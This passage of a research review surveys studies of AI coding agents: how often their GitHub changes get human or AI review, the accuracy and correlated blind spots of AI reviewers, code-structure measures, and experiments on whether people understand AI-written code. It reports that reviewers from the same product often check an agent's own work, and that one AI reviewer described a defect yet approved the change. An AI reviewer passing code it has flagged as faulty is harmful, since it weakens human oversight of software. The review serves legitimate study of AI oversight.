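RADAR does provide good evidence for the narrower claim that a company can find hundreds of thousands of changes that merge without human review and rarely cause incidents. Engineers still decide which runbooks to trust and how much risk to accept, and they can pause a runbook that causes trouble. They oversee types of change instead of individual ones, much as Google's engineers did when they used automated tools to make the same edit in thousands of files. This works for dead code because one decision covers thousands of similar cases.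 A rule for new features would be much harder to write, and those are the changes where an owner's knowledge of the module matters most.

### Agents' changes on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61% of the changes and comments only from AI reviewers for another 23%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

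In repositories where Duma and colleagues also had human-written changes to compare, the evidence gives less reason to conclude that maintainers approve agents' code without careful review.

| Same repositories | Changes by agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any recorded human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed (share of reviewed changes) | 8% | 25% |
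| Only AI reviewed (share of reviewed changes) | 58% | 53% |

Agents' changes were slightly more likely to get a review than human-written ones, and people helped review almost exactly the same share of each. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review. So the 61% figure seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how maintainers treat agents' code. The clear difference is that people rarely reviewed agents' changes without an AI reviewer also taking part.

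People also commented differently on agents' changes. About 26% of their comments on these changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding those instructions and other routine commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent changes and 74 per 100 human-written ones. A count of "changes with human participation" includes an instruction to fix a test as review, though a person can give that instruction after thinking carefully about the code or without thinking about it at all.

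Someone may still have looked at a change with "no recorded review". Duma and colleagues could not identify silent approvals and counted them as no review, whereas He and colleagues counted them as human review. The 16% on GitHub and the 68% at the company are therefore not comparable.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28% of 33,707 agent changes merged within about a minute of submission, too quickly for anyone to start reading and finish. Nearly all of those came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. About 43% of Codex's changes merged that fast, compared with 1% of Devin's and 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Many Codex users may have looked at the code in Codex and decided to merge it before submitting it to GitHub. That is more plausible than Codex users being hundreds of times more careless than Copilot users.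 There is no record of how closely they looked.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 people with code review experience, helps explain which changes maintainers choose to examine. Few respondents treated AI authorship as a reason to reject a change outright. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code once it had merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". Kernel maintainers described the same burden when contributors passed maintainers' questions on to a chatbot.

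In a smaller comparison, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of 281 agent-written changes with comments only from automated reviewers eventually merged, compared with 68% of 1,176 with comments only from people. The gap may not mean that AI review without people works badly. Maintainers probably comment more on changes they want and neglect the rest, so a change could fail because nobody was interested in it, regardless of the AI reviewer's comments.

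### What people raise in review and AI reviewers don't

Chowdhury and colleagues also found that many AI comments on abandoned changes were about unimportant matters, judging by keywords such as "crash" and "vulnerability". In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared what human and AI reviewers discuss, using a much larger dataset. It contains 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. They used a language model to sort the opening comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft, and checked a sample by hand.

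More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments either suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers often did both too, but they also asked questions. When a person had written the code, 31% of human reviewers' opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as one asking why a change removed a dummy credential that the tests had been using. Another 4% to 6% of human comments passed on knowledge, such as by pointing to an existing file that showed how the project usually handled a task. Human reviewers also asked for tests more often than AI reviewers did.

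Questions made up 17% of human reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, a smaller share than on human-written code. The agents' descriptions may have already answered some questions, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking an agent for its reasons. In the second case, review does less to spread understanding.

Developers adopted 57% of human reviewers' code suggestions but only 17% of AI reviewers'. In a sample of rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to, 29% were wrong, and for another 24% the developer had chosen a different fix. AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. But they had to reject or ignore about 73,000 AI suggestions, compared with 11,000 human ones.

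These reviewers are also out of date. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An AI reviewer received the code as it stood at the time, without being told that it contained a bug, and passed if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. The best model as of February 2026 found 48% of the bugs, and the best as of July found 72%. That is well above Sashiko's 53% on kernel bugs, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

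The 72% combines two results. The July model found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64% of the bugs they had missed. Its ability to find bugs that people missed is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer. However, the model also missed one in five of the bugs that people had caught, which is an argument against removing the human reviewers.

AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs they could recognize only by knowing other parts of the codebase. On 800 further changes from one company's private code, where more of the bugs were of that kind, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Modular design should reduce this weakness. The test counted only the known bugs that reviewers found, so it didn't measure false alarms.

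### Whether an AI reviewer is an independent check

A code reviewer can catch what the author missed, but this is less likely if both have the same blind spots. When an AI reviews an agent's change on GitHub, it is often the same product that wrote the change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent changes with an AI review, and the agent's own product had reviewed 208,145 of them. The share varied by agent. GitHub Copilot had reviewed 96% of its own changes that had an AI review, while the AI reviewer of Claude Code's changes was almost always a different product.

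A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an agent checks its own work before submitting it and overlooks 28% of its bugs, the same proportion that Yang and colleagues' best reviewer missed. Those are the only bugs left for the reviewer to find. If the reviewer also misses 28% of bugs in general, and the correlation between the two sets of misses is *r*, then the share of the remaining bugs that the reviewer will overlook is

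0.28 + 0.72 × *r*

With no correlation, the reviewer catches 72% of the bugs. At a correlation of 0.5 it catches 36%, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none. A high score on other people's bugs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will catch its own. The bugs in Yang and colleagues' test came from changes made between 2015 and 2026, and people probably wrote most of those changes.

Nobody has measured this correlation for bugs in code, but studies of other tasks suggest that it could be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to benchmark questions and their ratings of CVs. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among models that shared characteristics and among more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same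 answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. So choosing a reviewer from a different company may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will make different mistakes. The trend with accuracy also suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes may increasingly be the same.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. These figures probably overstate the problem for code. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, however differently they think, whereas a reviewer can usually find evidence of a bug in the code. The human figure also comes from different questions, whose outcomes may have been less surprising.

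*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the problem is built in, because an AI reviewer from the same model family as the author can only check the code against itself if it has no outside statement of what the code should do. This is too strong, because a reviewer can often run the code and usually see what the change was meant to achieve. Review by the same kind of model is also clearly worth something. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, at a company where Claude was writing most of the code.

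The argument is stronger when the author has misunderstood the task. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description or code comment. Suppose an agent is asked to stop the online shop from promising Sunday deliveries, and it wrongly removes Saturdays as well. If its description says that couriers don't deliver at weekends, an AI reviewer from any company may accept that, and so may a person in a hurry. An owner who knows that the courier works on Saturdays would object at once. The owner's review is independent here because the owner knows a fact that neither model was given.

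An AI reviewer can also find a fault and let it through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on changes that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 of these changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the actual defect. Haiku may have decided that the task did not require the behaviour in question. When the models rejected a change, they demonstrated the fault with a specific input or command in 216 of 232 cases. A team that checked only whether the AI reviewer approved would have merged all 28 changes that Haiku accepted, while a team that also read the comments would have had a chance to stop 16 of them.

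## Measurements of code structure when agents write the code

An owner can judge a change to one module without reading the rest of the codebase only while the boundaries between modules remain intact. Review records show who looked at a change, but not how it affected those boundaries. Researchers have therefore measured the code itself, mostly by comparing projects before and after they adopted AI tools.

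### What the measures count

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Decision points in the code, such as "if the customer lives on an island, add a day" | Whether the decisions are necessary |
| Duplication | Blocks of identical or nearly identical code | Two functions that do the same job in different words |
| Dependencies between modules | Loops of modules that use one another, and modules with too many connections | Links outside the code, such as a shared database table |
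| Violations of declared architecture | Connections between modules that the team's written rules forbid | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Churn | Lines that someone changes or deletes soon after they merge | Whether the edit repaired a fault or added a feature |

Many studies also count warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security flaws and awkward constructions. Some of its warnings are false alarms. A growing codebase can distort any of these figures, because more code usually means more warnings in total, and adding a lot of simple code lowers the number per line.

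### Complexity and warnings after projects adopt AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It matched 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It then compared the change in one group with the change in the other, a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity rose by 50% in a project that adopted Cursor and by 10% in its matches, the estimated effect would be 1.5 / 1.1, or an increase of about 36%. This method removes trends that affect both groups, but not a change only in the adopting projects, such as the arrival of an ambitious new contributor.

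In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. On average, complexity was 42% higher than expected and warnings were 30% higher. Both increases lasted. Duplication rose by 7%, though this could be due to chance.

He and colleagues attribute much of this to the extra code. When they held codebase size and other changes constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The projects may therefore have suffered mostly from the amount of code rather than its quality. Their owners still had to understand the extra code.

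The same analysis suggests that complexity slows later work. The coefficient implies that a project whose complexity doubles will add about 39% fewer lines the next month. (The paper reports a 64.5% fall, but that is the rise needed to reverse the fall.) By the same coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. He et al. think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

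These results cover tools from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Cursor released its agent only in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so many adopters began with a tool that needed close direction. The median project had only three contributors, so it would have had little need for separate module owners.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to 518 projects that had begun accepting changes from autonomous agents, using data up to November 2025. Complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%. Output rose substantially only in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. In projects that already used AI editors, complexity was higher than expected two months before the first agent-written change, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

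AI reviewers can also add complexity. Zhong and colleagues measured files before and after developers adopted 5,518 suggestions from AI reviewers and 3,467 from people. The average AI suggestion added 0.24 lines of code and 0.044 points of complexity, while the average human suggestion added 0.09 lines and removed 0.063 points. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, as about 23 AI suggestions would add one decision point. The AI reviewers also focused more on defects, which accounted for about 38% of all their suggestions, compared with 2% of people's, and repairing a defect often means adding a check.

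### Whether module boundaries hold

More complexity inside a module makes its owner's job harder, but it doesn't affect other owners as long as the boundaries hold. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted AI agents with 77 that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. They counted four "architectural smells", which are patterns of dependency that tend to make code hard to change:

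- loops, in which parts of the program depend on one another in a circle
- packages (Java's folders of related code) that depend on less stable packages
- hubs, which use many other parts and have many other parts relying on them
- oversized packages that do too many jobs.

The adopters' code grew 12.8% more than expected and their number of packages grew 9.7% more, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%. The uncertainty range for the change in smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have increased nearly as fast as the code. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam point out that this happened only because there was more code.

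They suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. That would be good for oversight, and it would also fit the Cursor results, though nobody has tested it directly.

The projects were well established, so people had drawn most of the module boundaries before agents were introduced, and six months is a short time for those boundaries to weaken. The analysis also left out some of the largest projects, which depend most on modules, because the measuring tool ran out of memory.

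The smell count is also a poor substitute for checking a declared architecture. Suppose the online shop has a rule that only the delivery module may read the table of courier schedules, and an agent makes the checkout page read it directly. The checkout page now depends on how the delivery module stores its data, but the change creates no loop or oversized package, so the smell count stays the same. Larsen and Moghaddam had no declared architectures to check the projects against, because such records aren't available for open-source projects at scale. They also didn't report propagation cost, which would have shown how far a change could spread.

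### How soon people rewrite agents' code

If agents write poor code, people might have to replace it soon after it merges. GitClear, which publishes industry reports on code, analysed 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. It found that churn, which it defined as the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks, rose as AI assistants spread. The analysis didn't separate AI-written lines from human-written ones, so it shows only that the two trends coincided.

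In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code until the end of 2025. The lines came from changes that agents and people had made to the same 215 projects. The study found that someone later modified 35% of the human-written code, 38% of the code from Devin, an autonomous agent, and 24% of the code from other agents, which worked under closer human supervision. These percentages give every change equal weight.

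The result depends on the weighting. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. Short-lived code makes up 91% of the total when counted by line but 1% when counted by change. When they counted every line equally in their own data, the supervised agents' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

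Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions, so the same team tried 88 combinations of defensible methodological choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost never appeared shorter-lived than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. These findings are good evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but weaker evidence that the code is good, because people also leave code alone when they don't understand it well enough to change it.

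### Agents that extend their own code

Studies of existing projects measure agents working within structures that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle extending programs they designed themselves. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. In later steps, it must add support for two more programming languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and then three further languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of the program. The agent gets a description of what the program must do, but no instructions on how to organize it and no access to the tests.

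Orlanski and colleagues measured "verbosity", the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and "erosion", the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. For erosion, they scored each function as

complexity × √(lines of code)

and calculated the share of the total score that came from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which scores 200, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which score 20 each. Its erosion is 200 / 400, or 0.5. If the agent puts the next feature into the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 25 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.6.

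None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test for the current and earlier steps at 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps by adding near-identical branches instead of writing one shared function.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects written by people, whose average erosion was half that of the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those projects, so human-written code often decays too. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' code, but this comparison is less reliable because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project was the gap between two randomly chosen commits.

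A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, has results for newer models. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons. Core tests cover only behaviour that the description states or shows.

| Model and effort | Passed all tests so far | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
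| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Average human project | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Newer models write much less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average. Erosion has improved less consistently. The best score for passing all tests has risen only slightly, from 29 of 196 steps to 32. That score is very strict, because an agent that misses one unusual case in the second step will fail every later step unless it happens to fix the mistake. In ordinary work, the agent would learn of the mistake from a failing test or a customer's complaint.

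EvoClaw, a benchmark that Orlanski and colleagues describe, also has agents build on their own earlier work, over 98 milestones. Pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, but EvoClaw doesn't measure code structure.

### Whether agents can improve structure

Agents could also improve code structure. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Teams have often put it off because it takes skilled people's time and adds no features, but an agent can do it with little human effort. Boundaries are also easy to enforce once someone has written them down, because a program can reject any change that crosses one, as OpenAI does with fixed layers in one of its codebases.

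*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 refactorings by agents in open-source Java projects and found statistically significant but small improvements in code structure. Agents explicitly aimed to refactor in 26.1% of their commits. The most common operations were renaming variables and changing their types, which can make code easier to read but doesn't move boundaries between modules. The study covers agents' ordinary work in 2025, so it doesn't show what they could do if a team asked them to reorganize a codebase.

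Agents respond to instructions about quality. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of steps at which it passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its code still got worse from step to step. Only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved over the course of the problems. More reasoning also seems to help. Opus 5.5 had much lower erosion at extra high effort than at medium effort, but cost about four times as much.

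Instructions may work better for some architectures than others. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two architectures under four sets of instructions and found that the instructions changed the structure of only one. An AI reviewer that checked whether related code was kept together changed the structure of both.

There is some evidence from real projects that written instructions limit the growth of complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the projects in the study of autonomous agents, checking which had files telling AI tools how to work there, such as coding rules. Where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 27% in projects with such files and by 53% in those without. The gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates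 are independent, so it could be chance. Projects with the files were also more popular, and may have had more careful maintainers or better models. Still, a few pages of rules take so little work that this evidence gives a team good reason to write them.

### Whether these measures matter if agents do the maintenance

Researchers designed complexity measures for code that people write and read. He et al. leave open whether the measures suit AI-written code. Such code might look complicated but be easy for a machine to check. If agents do all the maintenance, a 240-line function may be no problem for them.

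There is some evidence that bad structure makes code more expensive for agents to work on, too. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, while the share of the code that agents changed fell. But the programs also grew, so structure may explain only part of the increase.

People were also still doing much of the maintenance in 2025. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the modifications to agents' code by every measure they used. That has probably changed at companies where agents now write nearly everything. Even there, when an agent can't find the cause of a failure or the team doesn't trust its explanation, a person may have to step in and work with whatever structure the agents have left.

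For that person, the boundaries between modules matter more than the complexity within them. If the shop's delivery module is convoluted but other modules use it only through its interface, an engineer may need an extra day to understand that one module. If other modules depend on its internal code, the engineer may have to read much of the codebase. The engineer could ask an agent to tidy the code first, but would then need a way to check that it still behaved the same, and there may be no time for that during an outage.

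## Experiments and surveys on whether people understand AI-written code

An engineer called in during an outage needs clean module boundaries, but someone also has to know what the code is for and how it works. Measurements of the code's structure can't show whether anyone does. Researchers have tested this understanding more directly, mostly by having people write code with and without AI and then questioning them about it.

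### Cognitive debt and technical debt

In two blog posts from February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described cognitive debt as a problem for whole teams, which can lose their shared understanding of a system as it changes. Technical debt, an older term, means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Anyone who reads the online shop's code can find technical debt such as the same courier rule repeated in four places. But even if the code is tidy, the team has cognitive debt when nobody remembers why it treats one courier differently. An agent could clear the technical debt overnight by rewriting the module, but this might add cognitive debt, because the owner would no longer recognize the code.

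Storey's main example comes from a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey doesn't say whether AI wrote any of the code, so the example shows that a team can stop understanding its own product within two months, but not that AI causes this.

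Some readers, including Michael Würsch, objected that this was nothing new. They argued that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation should prevent such losses, so a team that suffers them has been careless. Storey agreed in principle but replied that AI makes it easy to add code faster than a team can understand it, so even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately.

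A stronger objection is that teams have always inherited code whose authors had left. Long before AI, many projects had a truck factor of one or two, meaning they would have been in trouble if one or two developers left. Storey's paper *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) concedes much of this, including that cognitive debt is not new. The new problem may be that people don't understand the code they produce even on the day they submit it, which experiments can test.

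### What programmers learned with and without AI

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment on programmers learning a new library. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, including a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

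The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both programs and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

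| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
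| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The whole AI group averaged about 51%, which implies an average of roughly 67% for the people without AI. So those who asked for explanations or concepts seem to have learned about as much as people who had no AI.

This doesn't prove that asking questions preserves learning. People chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway, and the groups were tiny. But the two people who scored 86% worked much like those who handed over everything, except that they asked follow-up questions afterwards. This took only a few more minutes, so a team could easily try it.

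The experiment probably understates what people lose when they use agents. Shen and Tamkin point out that typing a question into a chat window makes a person think about the problem, and some participants spent several minutes on a single question. But participants were all paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn.

### What later developers could do with AI-assisted code

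In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to change. In the first phase, 76 developers, 39 of them using AI, added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

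The developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who extended code written without AI assistance. Individual times ran as high as 13 hours and varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting code.

The experiment doesn't rule out that AI assistance makes code harder to maintain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment could have missed a slowdown of about a fifth. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used AI to complete lines or answer questions, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. Four AI users each added more than 2,000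 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660, which was an early sign of the volume of code that agents would bring. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that developed the study's quality score, but the completion times don't depend on that score.

These results are compatible with Shen and Tamkin's because the two experiments tested people in different roles. Suppose one engineer uses AI to add same-day delivery to the shop's delivery module, and another extends the feature six months later. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that the first engineer will learn less than by writing the code by hand, while Borg and colleagues' result suggests that the second will find the code about as easy to extend either way.

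But in Borg and colleagues' experiment, nobody in the second phase knew who had written their code. In a real team, a developer taking over code would often start by asking the engineer who wrote it, and an engineer who had let AI do the work might have less to tell. The experiment therefore left out the main way an author's lack of understanding would harm a team. It supports the objection that inheriting AI-assisted code is no worse than inheriting code from someone who has left, but the loss would come when the author is still there and can't help.

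### What authors know about code they have just produced

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well people find errors in code they had helped write and in code that was new to them. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers solved one small Java task by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in the two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The participants had to find the errors without AI. They had not known beforehand that they would have to do this, so they had no special reason to study the code.

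| Code | Share of planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Judging by the share of errors they found, people who used the chatbot understood the code less well than someone who had written it by hand, but they were about 60% of the way there from a newcomer's understanding. They also saved about ten minutes of writing and spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. At that rate, someone would have to inspect the code about 20 times before the extra inspection time cancelled out the time saved, though the extra errors they missed could matter much more than the time.

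Each task was only a single function, and people inspected the code in the same session. They remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code and 34% of those they found in chatbot code. This gap could shrink after a few months as people forget even the code they wrote by hand.

Results are similar for larger tasks, but they suggest that people lose more understanding when AI does more of the work. In *More Code, Less Understanding*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. They then asked each person questions about the code they had just written, such as which part enforced a limit. Participants could look at the code but not use AI.

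With AI, the median participant completed 84% of the task instead of 35%, and answered 87.5% of the questions correctly instead of 100%. After adjusting for the task and the person's experience, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by six percentage points. That reduction seems modest given that people completed more than twice as much work, but the gap was much larger among master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch, the task where AI helped most. They averaged 55% on the questions with AI and 93% without. Only about a dozen people did that task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

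*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to how people now work with agents. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

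The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent's users did little better than the others, even though they began with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this difference in starting code, the agent's users did worse.

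Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. This is evidence that people learn less from approving code than from writing it. However, the study used students, an older model (GPT-4.1) and questions that partly tested memory, such as which functions the code contained. An experienced owner reviewing a change to a familiar module might do better.

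Developers can also produce working code without understanding it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot. One produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution, while another produced code that passed only 31 but explained it well. For the other eight, test results and understanding agreed.

### How reviewers judge AI-written changes

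If the author may not understand a change, more depends on the reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. More than three-quarters of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
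|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases most often convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They typically block a change if they can't resolve an uncertainty in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They stop and ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

61% also said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. They relied less on test coverage as proof and more often checked difficult logic by rewriting part of it themselves. If reviewers do all this, AI-written code should get closer attention than human-written code used to.

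Developers' behavior appears to differ from what they report in surveys. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were no more likely than others to get a human review, and substantive reviews became rarer for all code. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarized by Rahman and colleagues, also casts doubt on the survey answers. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision that was labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

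A label on a single revision is a weaker signal than a colleague's history on a project, so the experiment doesn't show that the survey's respondents were wrong about themselves. Two smaller experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe did find that people treat code differently if they know a machine wrote it. In one, 28 participants checked and repaired code differently when told that it came from a language model. The finding about complexity may matter more, because agents have tended to make code more complex. If complexity makes reviewers accept more mistakes, review will be least effective on the code that most needs it.

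### Whether AI explanations help

An owner who doesn't understand a change can ask a model to explain it. The best test of whether these explanations help people spot mistakes is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that gives a condition that must be true when the program reaches that point. In the shop's delivery module, one might require the delivery date to be no earlier than the order date. That assertion is correct but incomplete, because it would miss many dates that are a day too early.

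Kaufman and Murali had 86 Python programmers judge whether AI-written assertions were correct and complete, and tested whether plain-language explanations improved their judgement. The explanations had no overall benefit, and poor ones could make people both less accurate and more confident. The estimated odds ratio for accuracy was 0.58, which would reduce someone who is normally right 70% of the time to about 58%.

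*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers who used Ivie answered 90% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65% for those who used a chatbot in their code editor.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Ivie experiment tested whether people knew what the code did, which they can learn from an accurate explanation. Kaufman and Murali tested whether people could tell when the AI was wrong. An AI's explanation is much weaker evidence on that question, because it can be fluent even when it is wrong about the code.

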